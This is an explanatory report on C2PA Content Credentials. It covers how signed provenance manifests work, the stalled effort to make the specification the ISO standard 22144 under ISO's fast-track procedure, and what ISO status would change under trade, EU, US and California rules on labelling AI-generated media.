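# The effort to make C2PA Content Credentials an ISO standard (ISO 22144)

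## What are Content Credentials, and how does a text become an ISO standard?

Content Credentials are digitally signed records attached to a photograph, video, audio file or document. They describe where the file came from and how people or programs have changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes the technical specification for them. In January 2025 the specification went to a vote of the national standards bodies that make up the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under the number ISO/DIS 22144. ISO has still not published it.

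Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. They set it up as a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that gives companies a legal structure for writing specifications together. C2PA (2021) announced that the coalition would address disinformation, misinformation and online content fraud by developing technical standards for certifying the source and history of media. It published a draft specification in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022. By then, according to C2PA (2022), Akamai, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, Fastly, Twitter and the human rights group WITNESS had joined. The coalition still revises the specification often, and released version 2.2 in May 2025 and version 2.3 that December.

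C2PA set out to solve a fairly narrow problem. Cameras have long written the date and exposure settings into image files, but anyone with a free editing program can change those fields without leaving a trace. C2PA wanted a record in which tampering would show and that would work the same way across different companies' products.

### One photograph, from camera to web page

C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a news photographer who takes a picture with a compatible camera. The camera first writes a set of assertions, each of which is a single statement about the file. These include details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and one or more cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the file's data, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. C2PA calls the assertion that holds the hash a "hard binding" because it ties the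 record to that image alone.

Every credential must contain two assertions: a hard binding and a list of actions, which for a new photograph would include "created". *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) puts the total number of standard assertions at 20, and implementers may define their own.

The camera then lists the assertions in a second structure, the claim, and signs it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the claim has changed since it was signed. The assertions, claim and signature together form the C2PA manifest, commonly called a "Content Credential". The camera embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

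When an editor crops the photograph and lightens the shadows, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the specification first checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then adds a new manifest, leaving the camera's manifest unchanged in the file. The new manifest identifies the original photograph as a "parent ingredient", lists the crop and the adjustment as actions, and contains a hash of the edited image, all under a new signature. When the newspaper's publishing system scales the picture down for the website, it can add a third manifest in the same way. The latest manifest is the "active" one, and only its hash can still be compared with the published picture.

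A reader's checking tool recomputes that hash, verifies the signature and then checks the signer's certificate. In the certificate, which uses the X.509 format that browsers also rely on for secure websites, a certificate authority vouches for the holder of a key. The tool traces the certificate back to an authority and looks for that authority on a trust list, either C2PA's own or another. If the hash and signature are valid but the authority is not on the list, the record is intact, but the check gives no particular reason to trust the signer. C2PA's list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software, so the signature in this example identifies the camera or the editing program, not the photographer.

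C2PA introduced an official trust list in January 2024 with version 2.0 of the specification. It now runs the list as part of its conformance program, which assesses products and certificate authorities against its requirements. Participants sign a legal agreement with the coalition and supply evidence that they comply.

Certificates expire, which makes it harder to check a picture years later. The specification's introductory example describes a photograph's manifest as remaining valid indefinitely, which is true only if somebody adds a trusted time-stamp. This is a signed statement from a separate authority that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. It lets a tool establish much later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. A camera in the field may have no connection to fetch a time-stamp, but software can add one afterwards, as long as the certificate hasn't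 expired. Without a time-stamp, C2PA accepts that the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential that passes every check shows that a signer on the trust list vouched for these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, as C2PA explicitly acknowledges. C2PA describes credentials as a complement to fact-checking, media literacy and the forensic detection of fakes. A credential can pass every check even if the photographer staged the scene or an editor typed the wrong location into the program that signed the credential.

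The history may also have gaps. If somebody edits the photograph in a program that ignores the specification, the last hash no longer matches and the chain breaks. A later signer can attach a new active credential, and in C2PA's view, a viewer can then still trust the file based on trust in that signer. The viewer relies heavily on the last signer, because whatever happened in between stays unrecorded. Version 2.3 recommends that each list of actions indicate whether it is complete, but this helps only when the signer knows.

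A file can lose its manifest when software strips out the metadata. The specification therefore provides "soft bindings", which are invisible watermarks or fingerprints computed from the content. A tool can use either one to look up the lost manifest in an online repository. Because the system is voluntary, a missing credential is not evidence that a picture is fake.

### Who votes in ISO, and on what

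Only national bodies vote in ISO, one per country, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom, so C2PA, Adobe and the BBC have no vote. For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, an observer (O-member), or not a member at all. The committee responsible for ISO 22144 is ISO/TC 171/SC 2, which deals with document file formats and the authenticity of information. Outside organisations can join a committee's work as category A liaisons, which may appoint experts to its working groups and propose new projects but cannot vote.

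Once a draft reaches the two late ballots, every national body may vote, including those that have never sent anyone to the committee.

The rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards. In the edition that applied when ISO/DIS 22144 went out, ISO/IEC (2024) laid down this ordinary route, which an optional preliminary stage may precede:

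| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote for 12 weeks. Acceptance takes two-thirds of those voting, and four or five P-members (depending on the committee's size) must name experts to do the work |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | The experts write the text |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | Committee members comment for 8 to 16 weeks, on as many drafts as it takes to reach consensus |
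| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies vote for 8 weeks, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO publishes the text |

The Directives describe the committee stage as the principal stage for taking national comments into account. It ends when the committee's chair judges that there is consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. A committee can choose to skip this stage in the ordinary process too.

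In the DIS ballot, a national body may attach comments to a yes vote, but it may not make that vote conditional on the committee accepting its changes. If it finds the text unacceptable, it must vote no and give technical reasons.

### Counting the votes

For a DIS to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast by national bodies may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps both requirements. The summary in *ISO Update* (ISO, 2025) mentions only the second, stated as approval by 75% of the members casting a vote.

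A draft can pass the first test and fail the second. In an invented example, 18 P-members vote, 12 in favour and 6 against. That is exactly two-thirds in favour, so the draft passes the first test. Another 12 national bodies that are not active members of the committee also vote, 10 in favour and 2 against. In total, 8 of the 30 votes are against, or 26.7%, so the draft fails the second test.

If one of those two outside objectors had abstained, or had voted no without technical comments, the count would have been 7 against out of 29, or 24.1%, and the same draft would have passed. A draft can also fail only the first test. If P-members split 11 to 7 and all 14 outside votes are in favour, only 21.9% of the votes are against, but just 61% of the P-members support the draft.

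### The fast-track procedure

Experts within ISO ordinarily write the text of a standard, but ISO's fast track was for documents that somebody else had already written. Under the 2024 Directives, a committee's secretariat, any of its P-members or any of its category A liaisons could propose that an existing document, from any source, be put to a vote as a draft International Standard (DIS). An organisation with a formal technical agreement with ISO or the IEC could do the same for its own draft if the committee agreed. International standardising bodies recognised by ISO's council could use an even faster route, entering at the final-draft stage with a 20-week vote.

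A committee member or liaison making such a proposal needed the consent of the organisation that wrote the document. The Directives otherwise let each proposer decide the criteria for choosing a document. ISO's Secretary-General then had to settle the copyright, identify the competent committee, and make sure that the text did not evidently contradict another international standard. That committee received the proposal, with the reasons for using the fast track, "for awareness". If the proposal came from a P-member or a liaison, the committee did not have to vote on whether it wanted the work.

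The text therefore skipped the proposal ballot, the working draft and the committee draft, and went straight to the 12-week DIS vote under the same two tests. On the standard timetable, this saves at least 20 weeks of balloting and consultation, plus the drafting time. But national bodies lose the rounds of comment and redrafting that normally come first, so their first formal opportunity to object is the DIS vote.

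If the draft passed and needed no technical changes, it could go directly to publication. If it passed but the committee wanted technical changes, the revised text went out either as a final draft or, once only, for a second DIS vote of eight weeks. If it failed either test, the proposal failed, and the committee decided what to do next, if anything. The ISO committee maintained a published text, not the organisation that had written it. For C2PA, which issued two new versions in 2025 alone, that would have meant a second text maintained by another body.

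A new "Adoption Process" replaced this procedure on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in a circular of 1 May. The main difference is that, before any DIS vote, the committee now holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree. A consortium can also apply to a committee to become a "Recognized Submitter". This takes an eight-week ballot with the same majority, and the status initially lasts two years. Each document the consortium submits must still pass the four-week ballot.

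ISO/IEC's current rules also leave less room to change a text at the end of the process. Comments that can wait are held for a later revision, and the approved text is published as it stands. If comments call for immediate changes, the adoption stops, or the text moves into the ordinary process if the submission form allowed for that. The originating organisation may now keep responsibility for maintaining the text, but each revision it proposes has to go through the adoption process again. If C2PA's specification were submitted to ISO afresh today, two-thirds of the committee's voting P-members would have to support it before the other national bodies could vote.

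## Who put the specification on the fast track, and what happened to it?

ISO opened project 22144 in October 2024 and sent the text straight to a vote of its national bodies. The vote closed on 1 April 2025. On 28 October 2026, the PDF Association, an industry body for companies that work with PDF files, listed the draft as "On Hold". No public source gives the vote count, explains the hold or names the organisation that formally submitted the text.

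### The people and organisations behind it

Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol was publicly discussing ISO standardization by 27 February 2024, when he gave a webinar on C2PA. The Linux Foundation's notice for it, *Introduction to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)* (2024), said the webinar would cover how C2PA "is being standardized by the ISO in multiple ways". The notice doesn't specify the ways, but he may have meant two projects that ISO later had in the same committee, one for the specification itself and one for its use in PDF files.

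Rosenthol had a role on almost every side of the effort. ICM Conference's speaker biography, *Leonard Rosenthol*, describes him as Adobe's PDF architect, with almost 30 years in PDF technology. In 2019 he also became chief architect of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which led to him chairing the C2PA working group responsible for the technical specification. He has represented Adobe at ISO, and in 2024 ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union picked him to co-chair their joint forum on AI and multimedia authenticity. Such overlaps are common in standards work, because the person who knows a text best tends to take it from one body to the next. These roles don't show that Rosenthol or Adobe submitted the draft.

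Andrew Jenks of Microsoft chaired C2PA in 2024, but his role in the ISO project is unclear. Sony, a member of the steering committee since March 2022, now co-chairs the coalition, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

Inside ISO, the PDF Association matters most. ISO lists ANSI, the US national body, as holding the secretariat of ISO/TC 171/SC 2, and the PDF Association as running it. The association is also a category A liaison to the committee and hosts the US group on content provenance. The PDF Association's *TC171 SC2 US WG13 Content Provenance* describes that group as dedicated to the authenticity of information, "in particular ISO 22144 and ISO 32008". A company that wanted to work on the text could therefore take part through the association, whose members may attend the international meetings if they tell its liaison officer beforehand, or through its own country's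 standards body, the only route that offers any say in a vote.

Under the 2024 rules, the obvious candidates for formal submitter are ANSI, the PDF Association and C2PA itself, which ISO also lists as a category A liaison. C2PA could have made the proposal only if it already had that status in 2024, and it isn't clear when it gained it. C2PA must have cooperated in any case, since ISO's Secretary-General had to settle the copyright before the vote could start.

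### Why a committee for document formats received it

On paper, the specification is a reasonable fit for the subcommittee, whose scope includes "authenticity of information" alongside file formats and long-term storage. The subcommittee also maintains XMP, a widely used format for embedding metadata in images and documents. The specification still looks out of place because it is used mainly for photographs and video, and the committee is best known for PDF.

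The same subcommittee had also fast-tracked an Adobe specification before. Adobe gave PDF 1.7 to ISO in 2007, and ISO published it as ISO 32000-1 in 2008, so Adobe's standards staff knew both the process and the secretariat. The subcommittee set up a new working group, WG 13 "Content Provenance", in 2024 or 2025. The PDF Association's *Current ISO work related to PDF* gives the group's purpose as extending C2PA's architecture to PDF 2.0, which suggests that PDF was a major reason for choosing this subcommittee.

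C2PA may have had another route to an ISO standard, through the Joint Development Foundation, of which it is a project. In 2020 ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee that ISO and the IEC share for information technology, recognised the foundation as a submitter of "publicly available specifications". This status allows an organisation to put its own specifications to a JTC 1 vote without needing a country or a subcommittee to propose them. The foundation had used this route for OpenChain, on open-source licence compliance (ISO/IEC 5230, published in 2020), for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software (ISO/IEC 5962, 2021), and for a second OpenChain standard, on security (ISO/IEC 18974, 2023). Recognition runs for a limited term, so these cases don't prove that it was still in force in October 2024, although the route had produced a standard less than a year before.

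There is no record of why C2PA's text went to the PDF committee, ISO/TC 171/SC 2, instead. The choice affected who would read it. JTC 1 contains SC 29, the subcommittee for coding pictures, audio and video, where the JPEG committee works. ISO currently lists ISO/TC 171/SC 2 as having access to SC 29's documents, but does not list SC 29 as having access to those of ISO/TC 171/SC 2. The photography committee, TC 42, does have that access. National bodies receive every draft at the DIS stage, so a country's imaging experts could still have reviewed this one if their national body asked them.

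DIN, the German national body, first assigned the project to its committee on records management and the long-term archiving of digital objects, rather than to its imaging experts. That committee is a natural match for a subcommittee on document formats, but the choice meant that archivists were the first to receive a 165-page text about cryptographic signatures, certificates and media files.

### The vote of early 2025

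Work began on 28 October 2024, according to the project's entry in the German register, DIN's *Authenticity of Information*. The draft came out in January 2025. DIN sells it from €151.10, although C2PA gives away its own specification. ISO recorded that the vote ended on 1 April 2025. If the ballot lasted twelve weeks, it opened on 7 January, ten weeks after the project began.

A small number of objections could have stopped the draft. ISO now lists 22 participating members and 13 observers in the subcommittee. If the numbers were the same in 2025 and all 22 participating members voted, the draft needed 15 of them in favour, so eight valid "no" votes from them would have defeated it. If the 13 observers had also voted, and nobody else had, nine "no" votes out of 35 would have defeated it under the second test, which allows no more than a quarter against.

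The standards committee of the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T), a scholarly society that reviewed the draft, decided on 19 March 2025 to vote "No" with comments. ASIS&T's *Standards Committee Activities 2025* (2025) also confirms that the draft was on the fast track, "which means with a positive vote, it goes to publication".

ASIS&T objected to the draft's list of normative references, the documents that an implementer has to follow to comply. The draft cited a version of Dublin Core, a basic vocabulary for describing documents, that is described on its web page as somewhat out of date, with a pointer to a newer text. ASIS&T also wanted the committee to decide which edition of the PNG image format to cite, now that a third one existed. It noted that the draft gave the year of publication for only some ISO standards, but conceded that this might not matter. The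 Dublin Core reference was the only one of the three problems that ASIS&T said "should be solved".

The reviewers called the text "very technical" and wrote that they thought the details were fine. They raised nothing about the signatures, the trust list or privacy, so this "No" is weak evidence of serious opposition to Content Credentials.

ASIS&T has also voted "No" over minor defects. Five weeks after its vote on the Content Credentials draft, it voted against a standard for archival paper because it wanted three related standards added to the references. Earlier in April it had approved a standard on assessing the impact of museums while asking for a similar addition. It at least had a procedural reason to be strict with the Content Credentials draft, since a "Yes" in ISO can't be conditional and a reviewer who wanted a correction therefore had good reason to vote against.

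The decision also did not count as a vote in ISO, because ASIS&T is not a national body. It received the draft because TC 46/SC 9, the ISO subcommittee for identification and description, is in liaison with the subcommittee responsible for ISO 22144. ASIS&T's *TC46 Ballot Reminder*, which concerns a different draft that reached the society through TC 46, includes a copyright notice permitting copying for "the preparation of the U.S. position". The vote on Content Credentials probably served the same purpose, giving ANSI one of several opinions to weigh. ANSI would also have heard from the American advisory group for ISO/TC 171/SC 2, which works much more closely with the text. The final U.S. vote is not public.

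### One project listed at two stages

After 1 April 2025 the public trail consists mostly of labels in registers, and the labels disagree.

In January 2025 DIN listed the project as ISO/DIS 22144, a Draft International Standard. By 13 July DIN was listing it as ISO/CD 22144, a committee draft, which is an earlier stage. The label was the same in July 2026, and the only draft DIN offered was still the one from January 2025. In October 2026 the PDF Association still gave the status as "Draft International Standard", but it had entered "On Hold" in the column for the next key date, where other projects have a ballot, a consultation or a review. None of the dozens of other projects on the page has that entry.

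ISO's own publications don't settle the question. A copy of the catalogue entry, ISO's *Authenticity of Information*, lists the draft as "in the enquiry phase with ISO members", but the copy is undated and may be from the weeks of the vote. ISO/CD 22144 doesn't appear in ISO's monthly lists of newly registered committee drafts for April, May or June 2025. Either ISO registered it in the first days of July, or DIN changed the label when there was no new text.

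The two labels may not conflict. DIN's entry appears under "planned document number", while the PDF Association reports the current status. If DIN's label refers to the next document and the association's refers to the last one issued, then the subcommittee issued a DIS, planned to follow it with a committee draft, and stopped. This reading fits both sources, but neither confirms it.

Outsiders kept expecting publication. In a report dated 30 July 2025 for vera.ai, a project that builds tools for fact-checkers, the European Broadcasting Union expected "ISO certification by 2025/26" (EBU, 2025). It presumably meant publication, since ISO publishes standards and doesn't certify them. By then the vote had been over for four months, and the German register already listed the project one stage back.

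### What could explain the hold

Judging by DIN's label, the draft may have failed one of the two tests on 1 April 2025. Under the 2024 rules, a return to committee draft wasn't one of the normal next steps after a successful vote, but after a failed vote the committee could decide what to do. This is an inference from one field in one national register, and confirming it would require a vote tally.

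The comments may also have required more work than anybody had planned. References like those ASIS&T complained about take an afternoon to correct, so they can't explain a delay of a year and a half. Larger technical comments could explain it, as could a decision to start again from a newer text. C2PA released two newer versions before the end of 2025, the first a month after the vote closed. Each release widened the gap between the draft the national bodies had seen and the specification companies were implementing.

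A third possibility is that C2PA and ISO were waiting for better terms. The procedure that replaced the fast track on 5 October 2026 lets the original author keep maintaining a published text, which should suit C2PA because it revises its specification so often. The PDF Association's page is dated three weeks after the change. That timing suggests they may have been waiting in 2026, but it can't explain what happened in 2025, because ISO didn't announce the new procedure until May 2026.

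All three explanations could be true at once, since a draft could fail narrowly, go back for redrafting, fall behind C2PA's own releases and then wait for the new rules. The first has the most direct support, though that support is thin.

### How Office Open XML recovered from a failed vote

Even if the draft did fail, the effort to standardize it may not be over. The best-known example of an effort that continued after a draft failed is Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft's .docx and .xlsx documents, which went through JTC 1's fast track in 2007 and 2008.

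The first vote closed on 2 September 2007, and the format failed both tests for approval. Of the 32 participating members, 17 (53%) voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all 69 national votes, 18 (26%) were against, just over the limit of a quarter. National delegations met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to go through the comments, and each national body then had 30 days to change its vote. Enough did so for the format to pass, with 24 of 32 participating members in favour and 10 of 71 national votes against. ISO and the IEC published the standard that November.

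Critics thought the procedure had been abused. One complained in *ooxml iso standard* that the Geneva meeting had really discussed only a few dozen of the thousands of open issues, and that the text had been "shoved through".

The Office Open XML case shows that a small shift in votes can turn a failure into an approval, but it is a poor guide to the timing of ISO 22144. National bodies reversed the Office Open XML result in under seven months by changing their votes in the same ballot, and Microsoft pressed hard for the reversal throughout. Under ISO's 2024 rules, a failed vote ended a fast-track proposal, and a revised Content Credentials text would have needed a new vote. The PDF Association's list includes no second ballot on ISO 22144.

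### The companion standard for PDF files

Work has meanwhile continued on a second project, ISO/CD 32008, which would set out how to use Content Credentials inside PDF documents. In *ISO/CD 32008*, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) describes the project's scope as extensions to the format "as formalized in ISO 22144", a standard that doesn't yet exist.

The first comment period on the draft closed on 27 August 2025, about five months after the vote on the main text. The scope then referred to PDF 1.7, the 2008 version, but the title in the PDF Association's list now refers to PDF 2.0. A committee consultation closed on 9 July 2026, so this project, unlike the main text, is taking the ordinary route through the committee stage.

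The committee will eventually have to deal with ISO 32008's reliance on the unfinished ISO 22144. It could hold ISO 32008 back until ISO 22144 is ready, or rewrite the scope of ISO 32008 to rely on C2PA's own specification instead. ISO standards may cite documents from other organisations, as the Content Credentials draft did with Dublin Core and PNG. Rewriting the scope would give PDF users an ISO standard for Content Credentials while the underlying specification stayed with C2PA, but it would also remove one of the reasons to finish ISO 22144. The subcommittee's next meetings are online, from 10 to 19 February 2027.

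## What would ISO status change in regulation and procurement?

With ISO 22144 on hold, a law or tender that calls for Content Credentials can only cite C2PA's own specification. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law requires them or a buyer writes them into a contract, so ISO status alone would not make the specification binding. The argument for ISO status is that governments find an ISO standard easier to cite than a document on an industry coalition's website, so it should bring Content Credentials into laws and tenders sooner.

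The argument that ISO status matters is strongest in trade law. It is weaker in European procurement, where a consortium's specification can take precedence over an ISO standard, and in the United States, where federal agencies have written consortium specifications into binding rules. The EU and California laws on marking AI-generated content mention neither C2PA nor ISO.

### Trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to mandatory rules about products. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes such a rule must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is about to be completed, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, if a rule complies with an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in the agreement, a WTO panel presumes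 that the rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complaining country has to rebut this.

One listed objective is preventing deceptive practices, which would plausibly cover a rule requiring new cameras to sign their pictures. Suppose a country adopted such a rule, specifying Content Credentials, and a camera-exporting country complained. If ISO had published ISO 22144, the exporting country would have to overcome the presumption. Today the rule might still be lawful, but the government would have to defend it without the presumption. Publication would also constrain governments, since a country that preferred its own signing format would have to justify not using ISO's.

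In January 2025, somebody could have argued that completion of ISO 22144 was imminent. That is hard to argue about a draft on hold.

The agreement covers goods and excludes services, so it applies more clearly to cameras than to online image generators and social networks, which are the main targets of the new laws. Enforcement is also weak. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

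The WTO agreement doesn't require international standards to come from ISO, so C2PA's text could in principle count as one without ISO's approval. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the responsible WTO committee set out six principles for such bodies, including transparency, openness and consensus. The Appellate Body applied the definition in 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. It held that the organisation behind one definition of "dolphin-safe" did not qualify, because countries could join only by invitation. It also required that a body have recognised activities in standardization and be open at every stage of writing a standard.

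C2PA would have a better case than the dolphin organisation, since it keeps admitting members and had over 200 by January 2025. But its steering committee is made up mostly of large companies, and a complaining country could ask whether a small foreign manufacturer or a national standards body has an equal chance to shape the text. ISO publication would end that dispute, which is probably the clearest legal benefit of ISO status.

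A separate WTO agreement covers government procurement and binds only the members that have joined it, including the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. Under its Article X, public buyers should, where appropriate, describe the performance they need rather than a particular design, and base their technical specifications on international standards. If there are none, they should use national technical regulations or recognised national standards, a list that does not clearly include a consortium's specification.

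A buyer could get around this by asking for cameras that attach a signed, tamper-evident record to each picture, without citing any document. But two suppliers could meet that description with incompatible formats, so buyers usually need to name the specification for a file format.

### The European Union

EU law is stricter about what counts as an international standard. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's basic law on standardisation, recognises only ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standardisation bodies. C2PA's own text would therefore not be an international standard under this regulation, however open C2PA became.

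Harmonised standards matter most in EU product law, and an ISO standard is not one by itself. A European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) adopts a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, to support a particular piece of legislation. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO 22144 alone would not create that presumption. CEN often adopts ISO texts as European standards, so ISO publication could shorten the process, but the Commission would still have to request a harmonised standard.

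Public buyers follow Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU. They may describe performance or function, or refer to documents in this order of preference:

1. national standards that transpose European standards
2. European Technical Assessments, which concern construction products
3. common technical specifications
4. international standards
5. other reference systems from the European standards organisations

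Buyers can cite national standards and specifications only if none of these exist. Each reference must include the words "or equivalent", and a buyer can't reject a supplier who proves that a different solution meets the requirement equally well.

The third category is open to consortia. Article 13 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets the Commission identify an information-technology specification from outside the formal standards system as eligible for public tenders, after consulting a platform of governments, industry and other interested groups. The specification must come from a non-profit organisation that works openly and by consensus, and there should be evidence of market acceptance in products from several vendors. The Commission did this in 2014 for IPv6 and DNSSEC, two internet specifications written by the Internet Engineering Task Force. A specification identified this way becomes a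 "common technical specification" and ranks one place above an ISO standard.

C2PA's own text, published without ISO, could therefore gain a better position in European tenders than ISO 22144 would have. C2PA could easily point to products from different vendors, but it might find it harder to show that its decision-making is open enough. The two routes may also conflict, because the regulation reserves this procedure for fields in which no European standard is expected within a reasonable time. A firm plan to turn ISO 22144 into a European standard would weaken an application for C2PA's own text.

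### The United States

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards developed or adopted by "voluntary consensus standards bodies", unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The White House budget office explains how to apply this rule in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, have an appeals procedure and decide by consensus. Many American organisations outside ISO qualify, such as ASTM, which writes standards for materials and testing. The rule mainly gives these standards preference over ones the government would otherwise write for itself.

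Under this test, C2PA would be weakest on balance because of who sits on its steering committee. ISO adoption could fix that, because the act accepts standards that a consensus body has adopted, even if it did not develop them. But the circular also allows agencies to use other private standards when no suitable consensus standard exists, so an agency that wanted Content Credentials would not have to wait for ISO.

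Web accessibility rules show that an American regulator can cite a consortium's specification directly, instead of an ISO standard, when the specification is stable and people already use it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). ISO and the IEC published WCAG 2.0 as ISO/IEC 40500 in 2012, but when the US Access Board wrote that version into the rules for federal agencies' technology in 2017, it cited W3C's document. In 2024 the Justice Department required state and local governments to follow WCAG 2.1 on their websites and apps, although ISO had never published that version. The comparison with C2PA is imperfect because W3C is much older and has a broader membership.

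### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The new laws on AI-generated content use looser language than any of these general rules.

| Rule | Who must comply | Wording on standards | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | "relevant technical standards" | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 942 | Large providers of generative AI | "widely accepted industry standards" | 2 August 2026 |
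| California, AB 853 | Large online platforms | Widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body" | 1 January 2027 |
| California, AB 853 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | The same | 1 January 2028 |

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, and to make the output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". Standards therefore serve as evidence of good practice, and the clause does not limit them to ISO's. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

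Harmonised standards usually give a presumption of conformity, but this benefit doesn't clearly extend to this duty. In the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the presumption in Article 40 covers the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not the transparency duties in Article 50. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, serves a similar purpose with less legal force. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

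The code names neither C2PA nor ISO. It does cite WCAG 2.1, a consortium's standard, so its drafters had no general objection to citing consortium standards. Its requirements closely resemble Content Credentials. Where a file format can carry metadata, signatories must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, then sign and time-stamp that record so that tampering can be detected. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for news organisations, concluded that C2PA was the only technology to meet these criteria (IPTC, 2026), but it isn't a neutral judge because it has built its own work for publishers on C2PA. JPEG Trust, a separate standard that ISO and the IEC have already published, also uses signed metadata, so C2PA may not be the only one.

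Using Content Credentials alone would not be enough to comply. The code generally requires an imperceptible watermark as well, because no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements. Text outside a file format such as PDF can't carry metadata, so providers have to rely on the watermark alone. C2PA also leaves time-stamps optional, so a provider could follow its specification and still fall short of the code. The European Commission (2026) adds in its guidelines on Article 50 that marking without a means of detection does not satisfy the law.

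ISO publication could still have some effect through the code's interoperability clause. The drafters wrote that interoperability standards were yet to be developed "except for digitally signed metadata", which suggests that they considered C2PA's specification, or something like it, good enough already. For metadata, signatories must adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" now. They also commit to implement further interoperability standards as these emerge, where this is feasible and necessary for their systems. A published ISO 22144 could fall under that commitment, but if ISO published the 2025 draft, signatories would have to choose between it and C2PA's newer versions.

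The code's recitals call for international and European organisations to do more work on metadata standards, and the code also encourages signatories to support consortia. According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines let providers rely on their own or third-party detection tools only until harmonised standards emerge that work across providers. If the Commission means "harmonised" in its legal sense, ISO status alone wouldn't make a standard qualify.

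### California's "established standards-setting body"

California comes closer to requiring a formal standard. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the original AI Transparency Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), in September 2024. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create. The disclosure must be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards", a requirement that an industry specification can meet without approval from a formal standards body.

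AB 853, which became law in October 2025, delayed the start of the act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. According to GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service, these duties begin on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and 1 January 2028 for makers of capture devices. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* requires the platforms to detect provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". They must also show users when such data reliably indicates that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a capture device recorded it. Makers of capture devices must embed disclosures by default, but only as far as this is technically feasible and compliant with the same kind of specification.

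The act doesn't define an "established standards-setting body". C2PA called itself "a global standards body" when Google joined in February 2024, but that self-description doesn't prove much. The debate over the bill is better evidence of what people had in mind, because an opponent and a supporter both assumed that the law would affect industry's own standards. TechNet (2025), a technology lobby group that led a coalition against AB 853, argued that C2PA and similar organisations were still developing their standards and that rigid mandates would undermine the work. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* welcomed the bill partly because it would speed up the adoption of voluntary standards that technology companies were developing.

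A platform that wanted to do less could argue that C2PA, founded in 2021, is not "established". A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, because the platform rule would then apply to very little. JPEG Trust meets the "established" requirement because it comes from ISO and the IEC, but it would be hard to call it widely adopted. Content Credentials are easier to call widely adopted, since C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of them.

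ISO 22144 would settle the question about the standards body, which makes this law the best current example of one where ISO status would help. It would help less if ISO published an old version, because companies could then dispute whether the ISO text itself was widely adopted. An ISO standard would also have weakened TechNet's complaint that the standards were unfinished, but not its objections to the cost of the camera rule.

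The camera rule is also the one most clearly covered by the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, because cameras are goods. The agreement binds California only indirectly, by requiring the US government to take reasonable measures to make states comply.

### Government guidance and tenders

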